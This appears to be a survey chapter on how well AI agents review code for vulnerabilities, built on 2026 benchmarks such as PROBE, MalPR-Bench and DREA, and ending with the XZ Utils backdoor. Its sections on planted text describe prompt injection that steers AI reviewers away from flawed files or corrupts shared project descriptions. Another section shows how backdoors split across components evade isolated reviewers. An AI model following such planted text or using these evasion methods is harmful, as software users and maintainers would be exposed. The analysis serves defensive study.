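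A whole-program analysis needs to cover only the callers that exist, while a summary must allow for other possible callers. Conventional tools can also record what each conclusion depended on and, after a change, redo only the affected parts of the analysis. For these tools, such incremental reanalysis weakens the argument for splitting a program up to save time. A language model keeps no such record, so after a change it must reread the code or rely on its old notes.

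### Language models with access to a whole repository

An AI agent normally reads only part of a repository. It searches for keywords, opens files that look promising and stops when it judges that it has done enough. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how many bugs this finds. They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs already present then that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked agents to audit the old versions without access to the internet or the projects' history.

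Paina and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna audit each of 20 projects in a single session. Each model reported fewer than 100 bugs across all the projects and found less than 1% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. The researchers then divided the projects into small groups of files and gave each group its own session, for a total of 740 sessions. The two models now found 5.3% and 5.8% of the bugs. Each session focused on its own group but could still open any file in the project, so the agents were not isolated. Better instructions, a description of the project and an extract from its call graph raised the shares to 7.9% and 7.6%. Most of the improvement came with dividing the projects, although this also made the models do more work. Luna's cost rose from $1 to $18. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of the ten models tested, finding 20.8% of the bugs at a cost of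 $1,185.

These shares are low partly because the agents found other bugs. A panel of models judged about 85% of the agents' findings to be real, and its verdicts mostly agreed with a human grader's. The agents leaned towards local mistakes. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of their findings but only 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. *PROBE* covers bugs in general and doesn't count cross-component vulnerabilities, but it is good evidence that an agent needs both access to the code and a plan for covering it.

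*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested eleven tools on programs with 265 known vulnerabilities of eight types, then on current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects. Two of the tools, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, were general agents that could explore the repository freely. The table compares them with the conventional analyser CodeQL.

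| | Codex | Claude Code | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known C and C++ vulnerabilities found, of 110 | 66 | 65 | 15 |
| Known Java vulnerabilities found, of 155 | 99 | 127 | 22 |
| Warnings on current projects | 44 | 131 | 6,874 |
| False alarms among the warnings checked | 20% | 79% | 85% |

The agents probably found a larger share of the flaws than in *PROBE* because they were looking for a named type. Some of these published vulnerabilities may also have been in their training data. The false-alarm figures are less reliable because Codex sorted the warnings into true and false, including its own. But people checked 621 of its labels and found 94% correct, so the large gap between the two agents is probably real.

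Codex missed 44 of the C and C++ vulnerabilities and Claude Code missed 45. In 40 of each agent's misses, the agent either failed to recognise what the project's own functions did or never examined the relevant use of them. For example, one function reserved memory with the project-specific function `nlmsg_new` and could return without releasing the memory. Both agents searched the file, which has more than 17,000 lines, but neither recognised that `nlmsg_new` reserves memory.

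When the researchers supplied a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, the share of memory leaks found rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL. Codex and Claude Code could have looked up every function on the list themselves. This result favours reviewers that work from good summaries, but the list was complete and correct, and one compiled by isolated reviewers might not be.

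Some false alarms also came from not following the code far enough. Claude Code reported a leak in a Linux function that can return early without releasing a cache, but the caller releases it in that case. Failures to follow data across functions or files caused about a fifth of Claude Code's false alarms and none of Codex's nine. Codex also checked more, making about 32 tool calls per warning compared with Claude Code's 21.

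Missing checks leave an agent with even less to search for. In libvirt, a program that manages virtual machines, one function let users change how long the program waits for a reply (CVE-2020-10701). Every line in it was correct, but it lacked the check that comparable functions used to refuse users with read-only access. Such a user could therefore set the wait to zero and disrupt the service. In *Antaeus*, Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026) tested a system on 35 flaws in access control or the protection of information. The system first reduces each function to its signature and the names of the functions it calls, so that a model can survey far more of the repository. This step cut the number of functions to examine by a factor of about 30 without losing any of the vulnerable ones. The system then gives a model each remaining function with selected context.

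With Claude Opus 4.7, *Antaeus* found 20 of the 35 flaws in at least one of three runs, while the best competing method found 13. It also raised many more false alarms than agents that explored freely. It averaged 342 per run in one repository, compared with 12 for the same model exploring by itself. *Antares* (2026) reports that when a flaw spans several files, models often find one of them but miss others along the call path or the chain of checks.

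### Accuracy as the context grows

Putting the entire program into the model's context, the text it processes at once, would mean the agent no longer had to choose what to read. Some models accept a million tokens or more, but they may not reason well about that much code. The available measurements disagree, and they come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), when nine models were tested on LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark, accuracy fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, even though the models accepted between 128,000 and a million.

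*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (Maharaj, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how models' accuracy changed with input length. On multiple-choice questions about Java programs, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 89.5% at 32,000 tokens to 65.8% at 128,000, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 84.2% at 32,000 tokens to 80.7% at about a million. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose with length on one set of questions about COBOL, an older business language. On another COBOL set, where the model had to write its own answers, its accuracy fell from 62.3% at 32,000 tokens to 32.0% at 512,000. Code review is more like this second COBOL test, because the reviewer has no list of possible flaws to choose from.

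The position of the relevant code also matters, but studies disagree on whether models do better when it comes later. Maharaj and colleagues found that most models did better when it came near the end of the context. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), models were more likely to miss a vulnerability late in a file, and its position mattered more than the file's size. *Trace Gadgets* (2025) found that adding unrelated functions made models, especially smaller ones, worse at predicting what a function returns. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found that even related code did not consistently improve detection.

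A model can have every file it needs and still reason incorrectly about the code. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a software test with its expected result hidden, along with exactly the files needed to work it out. The best of seven models, DeepSeek-R1, was right 69.1% of the time. In a second task, the models had to pick the files a test uses from a larger pool. Most of the files they picked were correct, but they left out many that the test uses. A reviewer that makes this kind of error will miss connections between components more often than it invents them.

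### One planted text, every verdict

The extra code in these experiments was irrelevant but not deceptive. Text planted to deceive is a greater danger to a single reader of the whole program than to a set of sealed reviewers. Suppose a program has 200 components from outside contributors, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing text that would fool its reader. With sealed reviewers, two verdicts are corrupted on average, and the others stand. A single reader of all the code has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of encountering at least one such text, and then any of its 200 verdicts could be wrong.

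An agent that opens only some of the files is less likely to read the attacker's text, but if it does, the text can steer it away from the vulnerable file instead of persuading it that the code there is safe. For example, the text can describe a directory as automatically generated, or point to an elaborate but harmless problem elsewhere. Agents already miss so much that the resulting report would look like an ordinary miss.

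Dividing the work between sessions does not remove this risk if the sessions share notes. *PROBE* gives all the sessions for a project the same description of it, which one agent writes after exploring the repository. *Antaeus* similarly uses one agent's account of the program's users, protected data and trust boundaries when it examines each function. Text that misled either agent could affect every later review, even if no other reviewer opened the file containing it. Armillotta and colleagues did not test this, because they assume an attacker who cannot change the program's code.

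## How do AI reviewers perform when the evidence lies outside the code they are given?

A focused reviewer can open the file that holds the missing evidence, but it must first infer that it needs the file and then find it. In 2026 several groups tested how much access to other files helps, and one also recorded where the evidence for each flaw lay.

### A correct block for the wrong reason

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, introduce MalPR-Bench, a collection of pull requests for testing security reviewers. It contains 89 malicious changes and 50 benign ones, from 44 repositories. They call a change malicious if it introduces a vulnerability or leaves one open, whatever the programmer intended. The malicious changes fall into four groups:

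- 33 come from project histories. In each, programmers had fixed a vulnerability incompletely and needed a later patch to finish the job.
- 37 reverse part of a real security fix, so the reviewer can see a protection disappear in the changed lines.
- 7 contain a real security fix with one of its checks left out, so nothing in the changed lines shows the check that should be there.
- 12 contain previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, which Chen and colleagues found with a reviewer of their own, PRGuard.

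The benign changes are complete versions of the fixes. A reviewer that blocks everything near a login page would therefore do badly on them.

For each malicious change, Chen and colleagues wrote down which vulnerability the reviewer should find and which facts in the code establish it. They then scored three things separately: whether the reviewer blocked the change, whether it named the right vulnerability, and whether it cited the right code as evidence. Two language models graded the reviews first, without knowing which system had written each one, and two people settled the disagreements.

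One of the 12 new vulnerabilities shows why the scores are separate. An automation platform added a web endpoint that lets a user resume a paused run by sending its identifier. The endpoint checks that the user may access the project named in the web address, but an unchanged storage component then looks up the run by its identifier without checking that the run belongs to that project. A user who knew the identifier of another project's run could read the run's stored conversation and resume the run. The document service had almost the same flaw.

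CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub, blocked this change because of how the user's browser displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would still have left other people's runs exposed. A benchmark that counted only blocks would have recorded the review as a success, as would a combiner that received only "safe" or "unsafe" from each reviewer.

### Where the evidence was

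Chen and colleagues sorted the malicious changes by how far a reviewer has to look to establish the flaw:

1. The changed lines are enough.
2. The reviewer also needs unchanged code in a file that the change touches.
3. The reviewer needs another file that is connected to the change, for example by a call or an import.
4. The reviewer needs another file that does a similar job but has no such connection, like a second handler that does check ownership.

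CodeRabbit reviewed 31 of the malicious changes, 19 from project histories and the 12 new vulnerabilities. It blocked 24 and named the right flaw in 16. Seven of the 31 changes needed evidence from a file they didn't touch, and CodeRabbit named the right flaw in none of them. Its 16 correct answers were all among the other 24 changes, where the touched files held all the evidence.

This looks like a clean result about distance, but the seven changes were also unusual in another way. In six of them, the flaw was a missing check, and CodeRabbit was bad at finding missing checks even when the evidence was close by. Combining the labels that Chen and colleagues give for each case produces this breakdown of the flaws it named:

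| | Evidence in the touched files | Evidence in another file |
|---|---|---|
| The code does something unsafe | 13 of 16 | 0 of 1 |
| The code lacks a required check | 3 of 8 | 0 of 6 |

If CodeRabbit's three successes with missing checks had been distributed at random among the 14 cases, all three would have landed in the left-hand column about 15% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with the view that distance makes flaws harder to find, but we can't use them to separate the effect of distance from the difficulty of noticing that something is absent. The two often occur together, because the usual evidence that a check is required is other code that has it.

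CodeRabbit's maker also does not disclose which model the product uses or which files the model reads. It may never have opened the other files, or it may have opened them and failed to see their relevance, so the zero does not measure isolated review.

The comparison with PRGuard needs similar care, because PRGuard, running on GPT-5.5, originally discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities. When tested on DeepSeek v4-pro, PRGuard blocked 22 of the 31 changes and named the right flaw in 22, while CodeRabbit named the right flaw in 16. On missing checks, each system blocked 9 of the 14 changes, but PRGuard named nine of the flaws and CodeRabbit three. PRGuard's whole lead comes from the 12 vulnerabilities it had discovered. On the other 19, each system named 12 flaws, and CodeRabbit had more blocks with the right flaw and the right evidence, 12 to 9. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the selection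 problem for the GPT-5.5 version and leave its score out of the main comparison, but the DeepSeek version shares its design and probably some of its advantage.

CodeQL did worse than either. Its standard security queries applied to 21 of the 31 changes, and it named none of the flaws.

### How PRGuard fetches evidence

PRGuard sits somewhere between a sealed reviewer and a focused one. Its models cannot browse the repository, but a program brings them selected pieces of it:

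1. Before any model runs, an ordinary program collects code around the changed functions. It takes their callers and the functions they call, code that uses the same data, and other places that reach the same sensitive operation.
2. A model describes the change: where its data comes from, what checks apply and what sensitive operation it reaches. If the collected code doesn't show one of these, the model has to write "unknown".
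3. A program compares this description with a store of 21 known flaw patterns. Some patterns request more code through one of four fixed relations, which are the caller that supplies the data, the code that uses the result, the definition of a check, and a sibling that does the same job elsewhere.
4. A model proposes possible vulnerabilities, and a separate model call tests each one against the code. This second call may ask for the definitions of functions by name, up to eight in all.
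5. A fixed rule sets the verdict. One established vulnerability means "block", a partly supported one means "comment", and anything else means "approve". A last model call writes the review and cannot change the verdict.

Chen and colleagues call step 3 typed retrieval because each request specifies a type of relation. The sibling relation is the most interesting one for missing checks, because a reviewer of `get_document` could use it to retrieve the deletion handler, which does check ownership.

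Chen and colleagues wrote the 21 patterns by hand, using 14 of the changes from project histories. They excluded those changes from all reported results, and no repository that supplied a pattern appears in the test cases.

PRGuard limits what planted text can do by working on a read-only snapshot, never running code from the repository, and never fetching anything from the internet in response to text it reads. Planted text can still mislead the model in step 2, and the later steps build on that model's description. The fixed rule in step 5 offers little protection because it only converts the models' findings into a verdict. Chen and colleagues list prompt injection as a remaining weakness. They also assume that the attacker controls only the proposed change, including its comments, tests and documentation, and they trust everything the project merged earlier. An attacker whose earlier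 contribution was merged could have planted text in the code that PRGuard fetches.

### Four amounts of evidence

To see how much the extra code helps, Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard with four different amounts of evidence on the 19 changes from project histories. The table gives the number of flaws each model identified, followed by the number it also supported with the right code.

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek v4-pro |
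|---|---|---|
| Changed lines only | 13, 6 | 10, 6 |
| Touched files, direct callers and callees, flaw patterns | 14, 11 | 11, 10 |
| All the collected code, no flaw patterns | 13, 11 | 11, 10 |
| Full PRGuard | 14, 12 | 12, 10 |

More evidence hardly changed how many flaws the models named, but it nearly doubled how many they could support. Of the 19 changes, 13 contain flaws that a reviewer can establish from the changed lines alone, and only three need another file. The results therefore don't justify concluding that reviewers can spot flaws well from a small piece of code and need the rest only to prove them. The four set-ups also differ in several ways at once, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to any one part of PRGuard.

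A smaller test, which bears more directly on isolation, covers 12 changes that lack a required check. Ten of them need evidence from outside the changed lines. With only the changed lines, DeepSeek blocked none of the 12, and GPT-5.5 blocked one, for the wrong reason. With the full system, DeepSeek blocked five and GPT-5.5 blocked six, including the one it had blocked before. At least one of each model's five new blocks was also for the wrong reason, but a reviewer that sees only the changed lines evidently lets almost all of these flaws through.

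The groups built from real security fixes show the same contrast. Both models named the flaw in all 37 cases where the change visibly removed a protection, but in three of the seven where the change lacked the protection, even with everything PRGuard could fetch for them.

### Free access to the repository

Chen and colleagues also tested review without isolation by giving OpenAI's Codex agent seven of the malicious changes and the full repository to search freely. They ran it twice on each change. For four of the changes, the evidence was in unchanged parts of the files they modified, and Codex named three of the flaws. For the other three, the evidence was in similar code elsewhere with no direct connection to the change. Codex blocked those changes in four of six runs but never named the right flaw.

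One of these three changes shows why such evidence is hard to find. In a workflow platform, eight functions that create and update records lacked an authorisation check, and all eight were in files outside the change. An agent cannot reach them by following calls from the changed code. Searching for the platform's shared permission function returns 92 places, and nothing in the results singles out the eight that matter. An agent would have to work out which other functions serve the same purpose as the changed ones, which it cannot do with a text search.

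PRGuard did catch this flaw, but it never blocked the second of the three changes, and Chen and colleagues had used the third to develop it. Its advantage on this kind of evidence therefore rests on a single case, which PRGuard itself had found. Free access to the code doesn't guarantee detection in simpler programs either. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave agents the full source code of four WordPress plugins. The best model found the known flaw in 63% of its runs, and one of the four flaws was missed by every model in every run.

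All the tests with MalPR-Bench are small, and most of the scores come from one run per change. When Chen and colleagues repeated PRGuard's reviews of 44 changes, up to a quarter of the verdicts differed between the two runs. A difference of one or two flaws between set-ups is therefore very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

### Does a map of the program help?

PRGuard selects code for its models. Giving an agent a map of the program and letting it do its own reading takes fewer resources. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) tested this approach in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, as part of a larger study of harnesses. A harness is everything around the model, such as its prompt, tools and any background information it receives.

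Galea Curmi and Wilde used DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs. It first searches for suspicious patterns to pick out files worth investigating. An agent then receives the names of a few of those files and looks for vulnerabilities, and the same model rechecks its findings in a new session. The researchers added further checks, including a review by a different model and a working demonstration of each new finding. They scanned a program that passes requests to commercial language models. Its vulnerabilities were not public at the time, so the models could not have learned them from published reports.

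The experiment with maps used CodeQL to produce a call graph with likely sources and sinks marked. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |

The study's main comparison is between the first and last columns. Gemma, the smallest model, rises from 13 to 25.5, while GPT-5.5 stays at 80, so Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that added context helps weaker models most. But the prompt changed along with the context. The minimal prompt is a few sentences long, while the detailed one tells the model to think like an attacker, lists more than two dozen kinds of vulnerability and explains how to rule out false alarms. The middle column, which shows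 results for the detailed prompt alone, separates the two effects. Adding the map helped only Gemma, and the other three models found fewer vulnerabilities with it, as Galea Curmi and Wilde point out.

I would not read much into the losses either. GLM-5.1 found 29 vulnerabilities in one run with the map and 55 in the other. GPT-5.5 found 88 and 72 in its two runs with the minimal prompt. With a map made by a different tool, GPT-5.5 averaged 91, more than it found with the detailed prompt alone.

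The agents in this experiment could very probably open files that nobody had assigned to them, although Galea Curmi and Wilde do not say so outright for the discovery step. The agents received file names and line ranges, ran in general coding tools such as Codex and Cursor, and had no instructions confining them to the assigned files. The prompt for rechecking findings even told them to read the relevant imports and follow the data from end to end. The experiment therefore probably tested focused reviewers rather than isolated ones, and the map only guided them to code they could already read. A sealed reviewer might gain much more from the same map, because it has no other way to learn what code calls its component.

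In another version of the experiment, the agents received a short extract of the map and a tool for looking up the rest. All four models found fewer vulnerabilities this way than with the same map written out in the prompt. GPT-5.5 used the tool in every batch of files that had a map, but Gemma used it in only 3 of 32.

### Agents pointed at one file

Galea Curmi and Wilde write that DeepSec's method follows accounts from AI laboratories that models find real vulnerabilities when simply directed to a particular file. They cite a 2026 talk by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Project Glasswing and the divided audits in *PROBE* work similarly. None of this work included a comparison group without access to the other files, so it shows that focused reviewers find flaws but not how many they would have missed without that access.

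Galea Curmi and Wilde's results are good evidence that the approach works. Across 24 combinations of model and harness, the agents found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities, and the best combination found 60.4% of them in two runs. At least one of the 265 involved several parts of the program. A user could make the program send its requests, along with the passwords attached to them, to an address the user chose. The program checked addresses, but an outdated route bypassed the check, which also covered only one of two spellings of the relevant setting. More than one model found this flaw. Galea Curmi and Wilde sort the vulnerabilities by type and severity, not by the number of components involved, so their results don't show how common such finds were.

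Agents also searched 21 C and C++ files, each with a known vulnerability. With the map, every model found one or two more of these vulnerabilities than without it. Gemma went from 4 to 5, GLM-5.1 from 8 to 10, GPT-5.5 from 14 to 15 and Composer-2.5 from 17 to 19. The gains are small, and the models may have seen these published vulnerabilities in training.

### One description for every reviewer

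In *Antaeus*, one agent writes a description of the repository in advance, and the reviewers share it. The description covers the program's purpose, users, protected data and trust boundaries, and the information it sends out. Each review also includes some local code, such as the functions that the reviewed function calls directly.

Armillotta and colleagues measured what each part contributes. The table shows how many of the 35 known flaws were found in at least one of three runs.

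| What the model received with each function | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 9 | 8 |
| Local code only | 11 | 8 |
| Shared description only | 13 | 9 |
| Both | 20 | 14 |

With Opus 4.7, each kind of context alone helps the model find only a few more flaws, but together they more than double the number found. This makes sense for missing checks, because the model can learn from the description that some users have read-only access and see in the local code whether the function does anything to stop them. The system found the libvirt flaw, which let read-only users change a waiting time, only with the shared description.

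In the first row, a model that saw only one function still recognised about a quarter of these flaws, although they seem to depend entirely on the rest of the project. It probably relied on general knowledge of what such functions ought to check. This approach produced 2,009 false alarms per run across the 35 repositories, compared with 1,732 for the full system. The extra context therefore helped find flaws without increasing false alarms, although with it Opus 4.7 missed one flaw that it had found from the function alone.

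When the agents explored the repositories freely, Opus 4.7 found five flaws and the newer Opus 4.8 found seven. When Armillotta and colleagues gave them a list of functions to examine, Opus 4.7 found 13 and Opus 4.8 found nine. GPT-5.4 in Codex found none in either case. The agents without a list missed flaws partly because they stopped early, while *Antaeus* examined every function on its list.

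*Antaeus* also filters its findings by comparing them with each other. If it has flagged many similar operations in a project for the same reason, it treats the pattern as normal for that project and drops the warning. This removed about a quarter of the false alarms from Opus 4.7 without losing any of the known flaws. The comparison needs only the reviewers' structured findings, so it would also work with isolated reviewers. However, it could discard a real mistake that is repeated throughout a project.

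The full system cost about $530 for the 35 repositories, compared with $290 for free exploration with Opus 4.7 and $40 for functions alone. For a project that wants sealed reviewers, the shared description may be the most useful part. Maintainers could write or check it once, and each reviewer could then learn from it who is allowed to do what without opening another component.

### Extra code without a question

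Pasting in the surrounding code is simpler than any of these methods, but it can reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li and colleagues trained two models to classify functions as vulnerable or safe, then added the functions' callers, callees and global variables to the input. Accuracy fell in all six tests, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. On one dataset it fell from 58.2% to 55.2%, where guessing would score 50%. The models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, are small and old, and the whole input had to fit into 1,024 tokens. These results are weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which can read hundreds of times as much.

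*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) tested larger models and let them choose what to look for. It splits the work between two agents. The Planner reads the function under review, identifies a possible vulnerability and requests specific facts. The Explorer, a smaller model, searches the repository with read-only tools and returns its findings. They repeat this about ten times per function.

One of their examples is a Python method that publishes a draft record. It first calls `require_permission(identity, "publish")`, which only checks that the user may publish in general, because the call doesn't include the draft. The methods for reading, editing and deleting drafts all pass the specific draft to the check, and by default everyone has the general permission to publish. Someone who reads only the publishing method sees a check, and needs those two facts to learn that it checks the wrong thing.

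Sun and Meng used 100 such functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and passes the repaired one, which would happen 25% of the time with random guessing. Without access to the repository, the models did about as well as guessing. With DREA, the share of correct pairs rose from 19% to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 26% to 34% for GLM-4.7 and from 21% to 30% for GPT-5.2.

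Some of the improvement is luck, because Sun and Meng found that with DREA, between 32% and 55% of the models' correct flags came with a wrong explanation. When only correctly explained flags are counted, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 23 to 36 out of 100, while the gains were small for GPT-5.2 (31 to 36) and GLM-4.7 (29 to 32). Even with DREA, the models also remained poor at detecting access-control flaws, getting at most 20% of the pairs right.

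### Sealed and focused reviewers side by side

None of these studies compares sealed with focused reviewers of whole components while an attacker plants text in some of them. The nearest thing is a further test by Sun and Meng, who gave DeepSeek-V3.2 four levels of access to the same 100 pairs:

| What the model could read | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
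| The function | 39% | 32% | 19% |
| The whole file | 57% | 41% | 26% |
| The repository, using the tools itself | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| The repository, through the Explorer | 80% | 45% | 42% |

The second row is close to a sealed reviewer whose component is one file, and the third is close to a focused reviewer. The focused reviewer caught more of the vulnerable functions, but it also wrongly flagged many more of the repaired ones, and it got no more pairs right. On this evidence, giving a reviewer access to the repository doesn't help unless something also controls what it reads. Sun and Meng suggest that the model was overloaded with raw code, since it took in about 442,000 tokens per function, while the Planner in DREA took in 88,000. They can't be sure, because the Explorer is a different model and may have contributed its own abilities.

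The result comes from one model, since surpassed, and from Python functions that someone had already selected for review. A reviewer of a whole component would have to find the suspicious function first. Sun and Meng also divided the work to save money, not to contain prompt injections. The Explorer's reports contain prose and code excerpts, so text planted in any file it opens could reach the Planner and influence the verdict.

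## Can a backdoor be spread so that no single component reveals it?

Unlike most of the flaws in these tests, which began as mistakes, a backdoor is planted deliberately. It is hidden code that gives access to people who know a secret input, such as a built-in password. The attacker can choose what each component's reviewer will see, and may split the backdoor into pieces that look harmless separately. If the pieces look ordinary enough, no sealed reviewer can find the backdoor, however capable its model is.

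### Components that also occur in safe programs

The document service shows how a backdoor can be spread across components. Its handler and storage module would each be harmless in a program where the other component checked ownership, and even the misleading comments would be true there. The service is vulnerable because neither component makes that check.

A sealed reviewer sees only the file, so it has to treat `handler.py` the same way in the flawed service as in the safe program. If it raises no false alarm in the safe program, it also passes the file in the flawed service. The same is true of `storage.py`, so the combiner receives two clean reports.

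The argument works for any number of components. Suppose a malicious program consists of components `c_1` to `c_n`, and each of them also occurs in some benign program, which can be a different one each time:

```
reviewer i passes every component of every benign program
c_i also occurs in a benign program
----------------------------------------------------------
reviewer i passes c_i
```

Since this holds for every `i`, the malicious program passes. The attacker needs no prompt injection, and a better model would not help, because no single file contains evidence of the backdoor. Any set of sealed reviewers must either miss the malicious program or raise a false alarm on at least one of the benign ones.

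This limit applies to reviewers that return only a verdict. If they also return summaries, a combiner can detect a combination of summaries that occurs in no safe program, even when each summary looks normal on its own.

### Allowing for false alarms

Real reviewers flag some benign components by mistake, and they might flag a malicious one in the same way. Suppose the attacker chooses the pieces so that each of them, considered alone, is distributed like a benign component. In other words, any given version of component `i` turns up as often in malicious programs as in benign ones. If reviewer `i` flags benign components with probability `α_i`, it flags the malicious ones with the same probability. The chance of at least one alarm cannot exceed the sum of these rates:

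```
P(any alarm on the malicious program)  ≤  α_1 + α_2 + ... + α_n
```

With 20 components and a false-alarm rate of 1% for each, the reviewers catch at most 20% of malicious programs. If the alarms are independent, they catch 18.2% (1 − 0.99²⁰). They also flag 18.2% of benign programs, so an alarm is no evidence of a backdoor.

A combiner would gain little by looking for patterns in the alarms, even if alarms are not independent. In benign programs, for example, they might cluster because one untidy project sets off several reviewers. But at least 80% of malicious programs and at least 80% of benign ones get 20 clean reports, and the combiner can't tell these programs apart. Whatever rule it uses, the share of malicious programs it flags can be at most 20 percentage points higher than the share of benign programs it flags.

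Reducing false alarms lowers this ceiling. If developers insist on a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per component, the reviewers can catch at most 2% of these malicious programs.

The ceiling rises if the pieces are slightly unusual. Let `δ_i` be the largest difference between malicious and benign programs in the probability that component `i` has any given feature. Reviewer `i` then flags the malicious component with probability at most `α_i + δ_i`. If `δ_i` is 2 percentage points for each of the 20 components, the ceiling rises from 20% to 60%. An attacker who uses many pieces therefore has to make each one look very ordinary.

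### A secret in two random bits

In a simple mathematical example, the pieces meet this condition perfectly. Somebody tosses a coin and stores the result, 0 or 1, in component A. In a benign program, component B stores the same bit. In a malicious program, it stores the opposite bit. The sum of the two bits, counting 1 + 1 as 0, is 0 if the program is benign and 1 if it is malicious.

| Program | Bits in A and B | Sum |
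|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Malicious | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 |

In both kinds of program, A's reviewer and B's reviewer each see 0 and 1 equally often. Neither bit alone carries any information about the secret, but the two together reveal it. Cryptographers use the same principle, called secret sharing, to divide a key among several people.

Each reviewer could send the combiner its bit instead of a verdict, and the combiner would only have to add the two. But as in the earlier example of public and private folders, the reviewers would need to know in advance which fact to report.

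### How ordinary can the pieces look?

A real backdoor is harder to disguise than a coin toss because it eventually has to start a command shell, skip a password check or do something else the attacker wants. Many benign programs start shells, but few image libraries do, so whether a component "also occurs in benign programs" depends on which programs count. A reviewer told only that it is reading C code has to allow anything that benign C code does. If the maintainers also tell it that the component decodes images, it can flag a function that opens a network connection. A trusted description of each component's purpose therefore makes a backdoor harder to spread across components, and the reviewers can stay isolated.

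In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of attack, whose pieces arrived in the outputs of several tools used by a team of AI agents. When the pieces stood out from normal output, detectors that looked at one output at a time caught at least 93.7% of the successful attacks. When the main cues were reduced, such a detector caught 30.4%, and one that used the whole run so far caught 44.4%. This suggests that disguise matters, but the detectors were simple statistical ones and the agents were not reviewing code, so the percentages don't carry over to AI reviewers.

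A worst-case analysis avoids the limit by rejecting anything that could be part of a backdoor. In the coin-toss example, it rejects both values of the bit and therefore every benign program.

The number of false alarms depends on how many benign components have the suspicious feature, and a project can make that feature rarer by changing its own practices. Maintainers could refuse data files that nobody can regenerate, or publish only releases that anyone can rebuild from the repository. Honest contributions would then no longer contain such files, so a sealed reviewer could reject the files without raising false alarms.

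### The XZ Utils backdoor

Both rules are relevant to an attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is on many Linux systems. On 29 March 2024, Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that someone had put a backdoor into the project. The same day, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), which advised anyone with version 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 to return to an earlier version and look for signs of malicious activity.

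The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) explain that the backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands before logging in, or log in with any password. They reconstructed the attack from XZ Utils' code history, GitHub records and mailing lists. One volunteer had maintained the project since 2009. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, was active from 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024. Jia Tan mostly contributed code in 2022 and mostly did maintenance in 2023, such as handling translations and the build system. Other accounts, which Przymus and Durieux consider puppets, wrote to the mailing list in support. Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to create and sign official releases.

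The attack depended on several kinds of material:

- **Test data.** Most of the malicious code was in compressed files in the repository, labelled as test cases. Compression libraries commonly have binary test files.
- **A build script.** The code that activated the test data was only in the release packages, which many people download instead of the repository. Release packages normally differ from the repository, because tools add files that make building easier.
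- **A speed improvement.** In June 2023 another contributor had added a feature that chooses between versions of a function when the program starts. The backdoor needed this feature, but Przymus and Durieux could not establish whether the contributor was part of the attack.
- **Other projects' software.** OpenSSH does not use liblzma. But several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages a system's services, and systemd's library does use liblzma.

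According to Tukaani, the website of the project's original maintainer, the files in the repository are harmless without the trigger code, which was never there. The maintainer therefore decided not to remove them from the project's history.

Sealed reviewers would probably have had mixed results. A reviewer of the test data directory would have seen compressed files, which such directories usually contain. A reviewer of OpenSSH would have found nothing, because the attacker had not changed its code. But Freund describes the script in the release packages as obfuscated, or deliberately hard to understand, so its reviewer would have had good reason to raise an alarm. Because that script looked suspicious by itself, XZ Utils is not a pure example of the mathematical limit. However, the script was outside the repository, so a reviewer of pull requests would never have seen it.

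Comparing the pieces would have produced more clues. The build script was in the packages but not in the repository, although many legitimate packages also differ from their repositories in this way. Freund also noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the supposed test files, which a reviewer can find out only by seeing both the files and the tests.

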